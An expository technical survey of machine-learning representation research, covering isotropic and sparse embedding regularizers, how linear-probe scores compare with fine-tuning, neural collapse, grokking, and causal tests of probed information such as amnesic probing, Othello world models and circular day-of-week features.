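Das and Chaudhari also checked whether LeJEPA reaches its target. They measured the participation ratio, (Σv)²/Σv², where each v is the variance along one principal direction. This has the same form as the effective number of active units, d·r, with variances in place of activations. The ratio is 2 for variances of (1, 1) and 1.1 for variances of (1.9, 0.1).

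An isotropic distribution in 64 dimensions would have a ratio of 64. LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, had a ratio of 22.6 after 40 passes through the training data and 40.0 after 200. They were therefore far from isotropic, though not collapsed.

One cause is that SIGReg is a weak test on small batches. A random direction mixes strong and weak directions, so the variance of a projection stays close to 1 even when the embeddings leave many directions unused. With few images, the remaining difference is hard to tell from sampling noise. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 embeddings confined to part of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Projecting onto more directions did not help, but SIGReg could detect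 the 48-dimensional batches when the batch size was 1,024. Because these batches were designed to pass, the experiment shows what SIGReg can miss, and the participation ratio is better evidence of what happens in training.

The other cause is a conflict between LeJEPA's two terms. The mismatch between an image's views grows with the squared length of its embedding, so training can reduce the total mismatch by giving shorter vectors to images whose views match poorly, such as a photo of a half-hidden ferret. These images tend to be ambiguous, with embeddings that point away from the center of their class. Length therefore comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Because the terms conflict, LeJEPA's accuracy is sensitive to their relative weight. Changing that weight moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

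Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian target into three requirements: the right distribution of lengths, uniformly spread directions, and independence of length and direction. They then trained the same network on ImageNet-100 with different combinations of these and averaged the linear probe's accuracy over three runs.

| Regularizer | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92 |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98 |
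| Lengths and directions only | 81.00 |

Enforcing the full Gaussian target more strictly raised accuracy by about one point, and dropping the independence requirement raised it by another. PolarReg, a refined version of the regularizer without that requirement, reached 82.42% here. On the full ImageNet, it reached 77.2% with a larger network, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA after the same number of passes through the data.

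These results do not count against equal variances, although the paper's title suggests that they do. Das and Chaudhari prove that if lengths and directions follow their target distributions, the embeddings' second moments are nearly the same in every direction, between 0.875 and 1.125 with 256 dimensions. If we treat these moments as variances, a ridge penalty of 0.1 removes between 8% and 10% of the signal in any direction. In practice too, the version without independence had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 on Tiny-ImageNet, well above LeJEPA's 40. The better features thus had more equal variances and a less Gaussian shape, which agrees with the linear lemmas. This comparison does not show whether deliberately unequal variances would help a linear probe.

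### A sparse target

Kuang and colleagues kept LeJEPA's matching of views but changed the target distribution. Each activation in their target is a sample from a bell-shaped distribution with center μ and scale σ, with negative values replaced by zero. The bell-shaped distribution can be a Gaussian, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, or another member of the same family. The expected L0 is the number of units times the probability that a sample is positive, so moving μ below zero makes the target sparser. The target's units are independent and have equal variances, so its covariance is isotropic, as the linear lemmas require.

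The regularizer, like SIGReg, works on random projections. Projections of a Gaussian are always Gaussian, but those of a rectified distribution change shape with the direction, so no single formula describes them all. Kuang and colleagues therefore draw a fresh sample from the target distribution at each step. They project both the sample and the embeddings, sort the two lists of values, and penalize the squared differences between entries of the same rank.

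Kuang and colleagues' network consists of a large image encoder, whose output people usually keep, and a small projector on top of it that ends in a rectifier. They imposed and measured sparsity at the projector's output, but fitted linear probes to both parts. The table gives their results on ImageNet-100. The "Expected" column follows from the formula for L0, and the non-negative baselines are rectified versions of VICReg and SimCLR.

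| Method | Expected active (%) | Measured active (%) | Encoder accuracy (%) | Projector accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100 | 100 | 84.80 | 79.52 |
| VICReg | – | 100 | 84.18 | 78.88 |
| SimCLR | – | 100 | 83.44 | 77.90 |
| Rectified Gaussian, μ = 1 | 84 | 87 | 85.08 | 80.54 |
| Rectified Laplace, μ = 0.25 | 65 | 74 | 84.98 | 80.76 |
| Rectified Gaussian, μ = 0 | 50 | 73 | 85.08 | 80.00 |
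| Non-negative VICReg | – | 71 | 84.48 | 77.74 |
| Rectified Laplace, μ = 0 | 50 | 69 | 84.72 | 80.40 |
| Rectified Gaussian, μ = −2.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 82.02 | 67.82 |
| Rectified Laplace, μ = −3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 82.72 | 71.88 |
| Non-negative SimCLR | – | 0.9 | 82.58 | 76.88 |

Kuang and colleagues report that measured sparsity closely follows the formula in several kinds of network. In these results, sparsity matches the formula less closely: both targets with μ = 0 should make half the units active, but about 70% are.

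Moderate sparsity does not lower probe accuracy here. The four rectified versions with 69% to 87% of units active score between 0.5 and 1.2 points above LeJEPA at the projector, and about the same at the encoder. The gap at the encoder, 85.08% against 84.80%, is 14 images out of 5,000, well within sampling error. This is what we would expect from the linear lemmas for codes with equal variances. The comparison between LeJEPA and VICReg is also consistent with the lemmas. VICReg controls only variances and correlations and scores within 0.7 points of LeJEPA at both the projector and the encoder, though the two methods differ in more than the shape of their target.

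Extreme sparsity lowers accuracy, and the encoder's scores understate the loss because the sparsity is imposed on the projector's output, not the encoder's. With 1% of the projector's units active, the rectified Laplace version scores 82.72% at the encoder, 2.1 points below LeJEPA, but 71.88% at the projector, 7.6 points below LeJEPA.

Sparsity alone does not explain this drop. The non-negative version of SimCLR is just as sparse and still scores 76.88% at the projector, only one point below ordinary SimCLR. Among the rectified versions, the Laplace target with μ = −3 leaves fewer units active than the Gaussian one with μ = −2.5 but scores four points higher. Scale may be part of the reason. The linear lemmas compare codes with the same total variance, but Kuang and colleagues by default set the variance to 1 before zeroing negative values. Zeroing reduces it to about 0.0072 for the Laplace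 target and 0.0012 for the Gaussian one. At a variance of 0.0012, a ridge penalty of 0.1 would remove 99% of any signal unless the researcher rescaled the activations first.

Kuang and colleagues varied μ and the shape of the target more finely on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell slowly as the share of zeros grew, and dropped sharply only beyond about 95%. Accuracy also suffered when the training target did not allow for zeros. It fell substantially when the researchers rectified the features but kept the ordinary Gaussian target, which non-negative activations cannot match because half of its values are negative, and sharply when they trained dense features and rectified them afterwards, before fitting the probe.

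## Linear probe scores compared with fine-tuning and transfer

Kuang and colleagues judged sparse and dense features by how well a linear probe could predict labels from them. Many people who reuse a trained network fine-tune it instead, which changes the features. The same networks can rank in opposite orders by probe score and by performance after fine-tuning.

A version of XOR shows how adding a hidden layer to the readout can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or +1, and the class is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Network A outputs both values, while network B outputs only their product, with the sign flipped on a random 10% of inputs. A linear readout can classify at most three of the four patterns correctly from A, so it scores 75%, compared with 90% from B. Now add a hidden layer of two rectifier units. With A's outputs, these units can compute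 max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), which sum to 2 for class 0 and 0 for class 1, so A's score rises to 100%. B's score stays at 90% because its output doesn't contain x₁ and x₂ separately.

Fine-tuning a network's upper layers can have the same effect as the added units. Fine-tuning all the layers can also repair the layer where B lost the information. A linear probe therefore favors features that are already separated, while fine-tuning favors features that a few more non-linear steps can separate, or weights that are a good starting point for further training.

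### Masked autoencoders and contrastive training

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a reversal of this kind in large image networks. The paper's masked autoencoder (MAE) learns without labels. It cuts an image into patches, hides a random 75% of them, and passes the rest through an encoder. A small decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

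The comparison set MAE against MoCo v3 and BEiT. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, so it pushes the representations of different images apart, as SimCLR does. BEiT fills in hidden patches as MAE does, but predicts discrete codes instead of pixels. All three used the same architecture, ViT-L, which has 24 blocks and about 300 million weights.

| Training before the ImageNet labels | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
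|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| BEiT | 52.1 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 75.8 | 85.9 |

MoCo v3 has the best linear score and the worst fine-tuned score of the three. BEiT is 25 points behind it on the linear probe, yet 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. (BEiT had some outside help, since the network that supplies its codes had learned from 250 million other images.)

The fine-tuned scores are also much closer together. A network trained from random weights reaches 82.6%, because ImageNet has more than a million labeled images. A fine-tuned score therefore reflects training on those labels as well as pretraining. MAE pretraining raises the score by 3.3 points over the random-weight baseline, and MoCo v3 raises it by 1.5.

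He and colleagues also tried a test between linear probing and full fine-tuning, in which they tuned only the last few blocks and froze the rest. The MAE they used had a shorter training run and a linear score of 73.5%. Half of its last block is a small non-linear network that processes each patch separately, and tuning only that half raised accuracy to 79.1%. Tuning the whole block raised it to 81.0%, about two thirds of the way to the 84.9% from tuning all 24. MoCo v3's linear score was four points higher than MAE's, but its accuracy was lower with one block tuned and 2.6 points lower with four. MAE's features evidently contained the class information in a form that needed a little non-linear processing.

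Changes to MAE's own design also affected the two scores differently.

| Version of MAE | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Decoder with 1 block instead of 8 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Encoder also receives placeholders for hidden patches | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Decoder predicts discrete codes instead of pixels | 71.6 | 85.3 |

With a one-block decoder, the encoder's last layers do more of the pixel reconstruction, and a linear probe reads the class from them less well. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to recognition, so the drop in score nearly disappears. In the last row, predicting codes lowers the linear score by 1.9 points but raises the fine-tuned score by 0.4, which is a more serious problem for anyone who designs networks by their probe scores.

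Results on other tasks followed the fine-tuned ranking. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, ViT-L scored 53.3 with MAE or BEiT and 49.3 with MoCo v3. On ADE20K, a test of labeling every pixel with a category, it scored 53.6 with MAE, 53.3 with BEiT and 49.1 with MoCo v3. He and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for these tasks too, so the results show that fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy predicts fine-tuned performance on other tasks, but they don't show which features would be best if the network had to stay frozen.

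### Attentive probes and frozen dense tasks

Fully fine-tuning a large encoder for many tasks takes a lot of compute. Researchers who want to keep the encoder frozen can use a more flexible readout, such as an attentive probe. The probe scores each image patch from its activations, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and classifies the weighted average of the patches' activations. Because the weights depend on the image, the probe as a whole is not linear.

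Attention pooling helps when the relevant object is small. Suppose a bird fills 10 of an image's 196 patches, and one unit outputs 1 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. Average pooling reduces the unit's output to 0.05. If an attention probe scores the bird's patches 4 points higher than the others, each bird patch gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of any other patch, and the pooled output is 0.75. A linear probe on the averaged activations could therefore miss the bird even though the unit detects it clearly in individual patches.

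In a frozen dense task, the encoder stays fixed and a readout predicts a property of each patch, such as object category or distance from the camera, without pooling the features. This tests for spatial detail, which predicting one label per image may not require. An encoder can do well on a pooled probe and badly on a dense task if every patch carries the same summary of the whole image.

Recent studies still use different readouts. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) and Das and Chaudhari (2026) used a linear probe, while Bai and colleagues (2026) used an attentive one. Scores from the two kinds of probe are not directly comparable. An attentive probe also needs a baseline, such as an untrained encoder, because of the problem Hewitt and Liang found with flexible probes.

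### Losses that separate the training classes

A linear probe on ImageNet undervalued MAE's features. A high score on one set of classes can also be a poor guide to the score on another, even when both readouts are linear. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with each of nine training losses. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to eight other datasets, including photographs of food, birds, cars and flowers.

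For each network, they also measured how tightly the activation vectors of a class cluster in the layer before the output. The measure uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall).

It is 0 if the vectors for images of the same class are as far apart as those for any other images, and 1 if they all point in the same direction. It describes the whole vector, unlike class selectivity, which describes a single unit. The table gives results for six of the losses, with accuracies in percent.

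| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation R² | Cars, linear | Pets, linear | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

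Softmax, the standard loss, gives the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best linear transfer on most datasets. Linear accuracy averaged over all eight datasets is about 76% with softmax, 66% with cosine softmax and 48% with squared error. Losses that separate the ImageNet classes more strongly produce features that transfer worse, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and linear accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. The lowest temperature they tried, 0.01, reduced ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points but gave the best features for nearly all the other datasets. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of losses that class separation itself makes features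 transfer less well, although temperature could affect other properties too.

The pets dataset is an exception. Its scores barely fall except with squared error, and they rise when class separation is slightly greater than with softmax. Of its 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so a network that separates ImageNet's classes already separates most of these breeds. Likewise, when Kornblith and colleagues refitted the ImageNet readout from only 40,000 images, the networks with more class separation did better. They describe such networks as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

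Fine-tuning nearly removes the differences, as the last column shows. As measured by CKA, the networks' layers are very similar for the first two thirds of the network and diverge only near the output. Fine-tuning changes those last layers most, which is probably why the differences nearly disappear.

The losses also changed how sparse the features were. In the pooled layer before the output, 92.8% of activations were non-zero with softmax, compared with fewer than 25% with cosine softmax, logit normalization or squared error. These sparser features were among the worst for linear transfer. The sparsity may not have caused the poor transfer, because the same three losses also increased class separation, which can discard detail in dense features too.

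Kornblith and colleagues tested moderately large networks trained with labels on ImageNet and confirmed their main findings on a second architecture, Inception v3. They point out that a larger training set with more classes might weaken the trade-off, because a later task would be more likely to share classes with it.

### Neural collapse

The limiting case of class separation has its own name. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied classifiers that continue to train after their training error has reached zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), they describe how the last layer's activations then approach a simple geometric pattern, which they call neural collapse:

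- Within each class, the activation vectors converge to the class mean.
- Measured from their common center, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). Three means form an equilateral triangle, and a thousand are almost perpendicular to one another.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.

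A code with one unit per class meets this definition if each unit always fires at the same strength for its own class and never for another. Its L0 is 1, and a linear readout recovers the training classes without error. But if one of those classes is "dog", every dog produces the same vector, so the code is useless for telling breeds apart despite its ideal scores for sparsity and linear readability. DiCarlo and Cox's collapsed manifolds lose pose in the same way. A dense rotation of the code would also lose the breed, so sparsity does not cause the loss.

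Real networks only approach this limit. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. The ridge formula shows how a probe loses detail as collapse proceeds. Suppose the difference between two breeds lies along a direction with variance 1, and the probe has a ridge penalty of 0.01. The probe keeps 99% of the signal. If training shrinks the spread within the class tenfold, the variance falls to 0.01 and the probe keeps half. If the spread shrinks a hundredfold, the probe keeps 1%. Standardizing each unit before fitting the probe would not help much, because most of a unit's remaining variance comes from differences between classes.

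It is less clear whether collapse helps on the original task. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it an often beneficial alignment of features and output weights, and *Trojan Cleansing* cites Papyan and colleagues' finding that training into this phase improved generalization and robustness. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance, both on new inputs of the same kind and in transfer. Activations that have collapsed on training images may not collapse on test images, so perfect readability on the training set is not enough to predict performance on new inputs or in transfer.

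### When a linear probe beats fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also lose information. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted trained image networks to one kind of data and tested them on another. In one case, they adapted the networks to sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In another, they used satellite images of North America for training and images of Africa and Europe for testing. They compared a linear probe, fine-tuning, and a two-step method that fits the probe and then fine-tunes from there.

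| Test data | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Probe, then fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as training, average of 6 datasets | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 datasets | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to other styles | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| North America to Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to a close copy, CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

The probe beats fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the training data. The average gap of 6.9 points comes mostly from three datasets where the probe leads by 18 to 24 points. The median gap is 4.5 points.

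Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a linear model, in which fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs cover. For example, suppose the true output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the trained network supplies one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A readout multiplies this feature by v, so the ideal value is v = 2. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in all the new training data.

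A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 2, which is correct for every input, including those with a non-zero x₂. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 2. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero during training. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

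Starting from the probe's solution would fix this, because the error is already zero at v = 2 and nothing needs to change. This is the reasoning behind the two-step method. With imperfect features some adjustment remains, but a good starting readout keeps it small. Stopping early would not fix the problem, since v never reaches 2.

The measurements are consistent with parts of this explanation. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose when to stop fine-tuning, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. On one dataset of animal photographs, they found that fine-tuning moved the activation vectors by an average of 0.0188 for inputs like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted inputs. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the linear model, where some inputs' features don't move at all. The two-step method moved both groups'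 vectors by only about 0.001, which is better evidence that the starting readout matters.

The probe's advantage requires good features, because the probe can only use what is already readable from the frozen representation. In the example above, the one feature was already exactly right. With features from an older training method, fine-tuning could do better on shifted data too.

### Representation and readout during grokking

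A network's representation and its readout can also improve at different speeds within a single training run. Grokking is an extreme case in which training accuracy reaches 100% early, while test accuracy stays near chance and rises only much later. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied it by writing the network as

f(x) = Wφ(x),

where φ(x) is the final hidden layer's activation vector and W holds the weights of the linear output layer. Their tasks included adding two numbers modulo 113 and composing two rearrangements of five objects.

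To track the representation, they projected the activations onto random subspaces of progressively fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which a hyperplane separates the classes half the time. It is inversely related to manifold capacity, so the classes are easier to separate when it is lower. To track the readout, they measured how well the similarities between activation vectors matched the labels, separately for training and test inputs. If the match is better on training inputs, changes to W mostly improve the fit to those inputs.

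The critical dimension fell throughout training. About 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The mismatch between training and test inputs was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% but before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves gradually while the readout fits the training data faster. The evidence for early progress is weaker where only 5% of the fall on test inputs came early.

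Linear probes for subtraction were also fitted to frozen networks trained on modular addition. Late in the networks' training, probes on networks that had grokked reached higher test accuracy than probes on networks trained with settings that avoid grokking. The same held for a related pair of permutation tasks.

In an earlier example of grokking on MNIST digits, by contrast, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before the delayed rise in test accuracy, so training was making the representation worse. That run used only 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their normal size. The delay disappeared with 10,000 images and initial weights of normal size, but the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

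Chou and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from such cases. They write that final-layer representations can have poor linear structure even when training accuracy is high, because the network gets around this through its non-linear layers. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own equation. The only step after φ(x) is multiplication by W. If the network classifies every training input correctly, W is itself a linear readout of φ(x) with 100% training accuracy, and no later non-linear layer exists to help it. (Two of their three transformers normalize the vector just before the output layer, so there the argument applies to the normalized vector.)

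The claim can still be true of an earlier layer, because later layers may separate inputs that a linear readout cannot. It can also be true of the final layer on test inputs, because a W that fits all the training inputs may be wrong on most new ones, and another readout may do no better.

The choice of probe also affects the score. Chou and colleagues used strong weight decay, so that their probe's score would reflect structure rather than memorization, and trained it for only 200 steps. At their learning rate, each weight can move by only about 0.2 in that time. A class difference of 0.01 in one unit would then change the probe's output by about 0.002, which the other weights' random starting values could easily mask. W has no such limit and can grow large enough to use the difference. A low probe score on the training inputs would therefore mean that 200 steps of training did not produce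 a readout with small weights, even though a perfect readout was already in place.

The labels used for training and scoring can also differ. In another experiment, Chou and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing up to 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. The probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network's own readout did, on both training and test images. The readout had also learned to reproduce the wrong labels, so its accuracy on the training labels doesn't measure how readable the correct labels are.

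## Information that can be read out compared with information the network uses

A probe score measures what a readout can predict from a frozen representation. The rest of the network may not use that information, or it may use information that the probe misses. Both can happen in a layer with two units, x₁ and x₂, that each take the value −1 or +1. If the later layers output only x₁, a linear probe can still read x₂ perfectly, even though changing x₂ has no effect on the output. If the later layers compute the XOR of x₁ and x₂, changing either unit always changes the output, but no linear probe can recover the XOR from this layer.

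To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change some of its activations, run the later layers on the result and see how the output changes. One common method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of the full data for comparison. They repeated this with singular subjects and singular objects, then probed every encoder on a set of sentences that included both values of the property.

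The restriction made little difference. In one recurrent encoder, the probe identified tense with 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing gives 50%. Across four encoders and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the readable information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the same encoder started from random word vectors and trained on the full data, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But encoders can also retain information that the training task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance. Encoders with fewer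 hidden units did the task equally well but scored lower on the probe, which suggests that encoders keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

These probes had a hidden layer, so the results are not strictly about linear readability. Ravichander and colleagues also showed that the task didn't need tense, which is weaker than showing that the encoder didn't use it. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one.

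### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly in BERT, a language model that predicts words. Their procedure removes a property from the last layer's activations:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. For one weight vector w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w. With w = (0.6, 0.8), for example, (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), and the weighted sum is now zero.
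3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most frequent label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how many words it still predicts correctly.

Any damage to the activations could lower word accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

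| Property | Directions removed | Most frequent label | Probe | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
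| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations far better than guessing, yet removing this information does not harm BERT's predictions. A probe can also read parts of speech, and removing that information does much more harm than removing random directions. The comparison is less informative for grammatical relations, because removing them takes out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which destroys most of its predictions even if the directions are chosen at random.

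Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. The rank correlation over the six properties has a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. Six properties are too few to establish that no relationship exists, and raw accuracies are hard to compare when guessing scores 86% on one property and 11% on another. Subtracting those baselines raises the rank correlation between probe accuracy and lost word accuracy to 0.77. However, the properties are in the same order when ranked by lost word accuracy as when ranked by the number of directions removed, so some of the effect may reflect how many directions were removed.

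The phrase boundaries are better evidence, though they too depend on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Earlier layers may also have used the information, since removing phrase boundaries with the word hidden did the most harm in layers 5 to 7.

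The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, while letting the model see the word itself. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, so those layers had largely made part of speech readable again.

This procedure can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than the procedure did, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. Two newer methods did more harm than random removal in all three cases. One of them, mean projection, removes only the directions that separate the classes' average activations, which is at most 11 directions for 12 parts of speech.

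### Both errors in one network

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that linear probes can read out information poorly even when a network uses it, and can also read out information that the network doesn't use. They fine-tuned an image network to count black shapes. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and takes its answer from a separate vector. When they copied the middle-layer activations of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count only weakly from those activations. In the last layers, probes on the shapes' patches were over 90% accurate, but copying those activations had no effect.

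The network's design partly explains the last result, because after the final exchange between patches no path leads from a shape's patch to the answer. The middle-layer result may partly reflect a difference between the tests. The probe had to distinguish exact counts from 1 to 10, while patching only had to change the answer from 1 to 2, so a rough count could have been enough.

Probe scores can also fail to show which layer matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, although the layers differ in their causal effects. In BAGEL, another such model, probe accuracy was at least 0.999 at every layer, but changing up to 16 directions at the tested layer had no selective effect.

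### Relabeling the Othello board

A probe can miss information that a network uses if the researcher chooses the wrong labels. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language-model architecture to predict legal moves from only the list of earlier moves. They probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty, and non-linear probes did better than linear ones. Changing the activations to represent a different board could change the predicted moves, so the network evidently used some form of the board state.

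Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The board state was then linearly readable, and adding vectors to the activations or subtracting them was enough to control the predicted moves. Using the new labels, Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, report that linear probe accuracy rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

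The old labels failed because they contain an XOR. Write a disc's color as +1 for black and −1 for white, the player to move in the same way, and ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

color = ownership × player to move.

A linear probe can read a disc's ownership and the player to move from the activations, but it cannot multiply them to get the disc's color, as a non-linear probe can. Ownership is the more natural quantity in Othello because the legality of a move depends on which discs are the player's own, not on their color. The non-linear probe's success correctly showed that the information was present, but its advantage over the linear probe was little evidence of how the network stored it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

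### Circles

Sometimes a single direction cannot represent a quantity even when the labels are right. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months. Day α lies near the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Projecting the circle onto any one direction gives the same value to different points. For example, if Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate. Two linear readouts together recover the position, so the circle is still linearly readable in the sense used for probes.

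For their causal test, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, which is about chance. The circle alone is evidently not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

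*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a model that can do arithmetic with months, Llama-3.1-8B, doesn't use the circular representation of months to do it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers located these steps with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a small set of directions so that swapping activations along them changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. When they patched the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Patching the sum from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February.

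These results fit those of Engels and colleagues. Moving the activations for "Monday" shows that the circle encodes which day the prompt names, while the addition happens later, at the last word. The sum appears at that word at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25.

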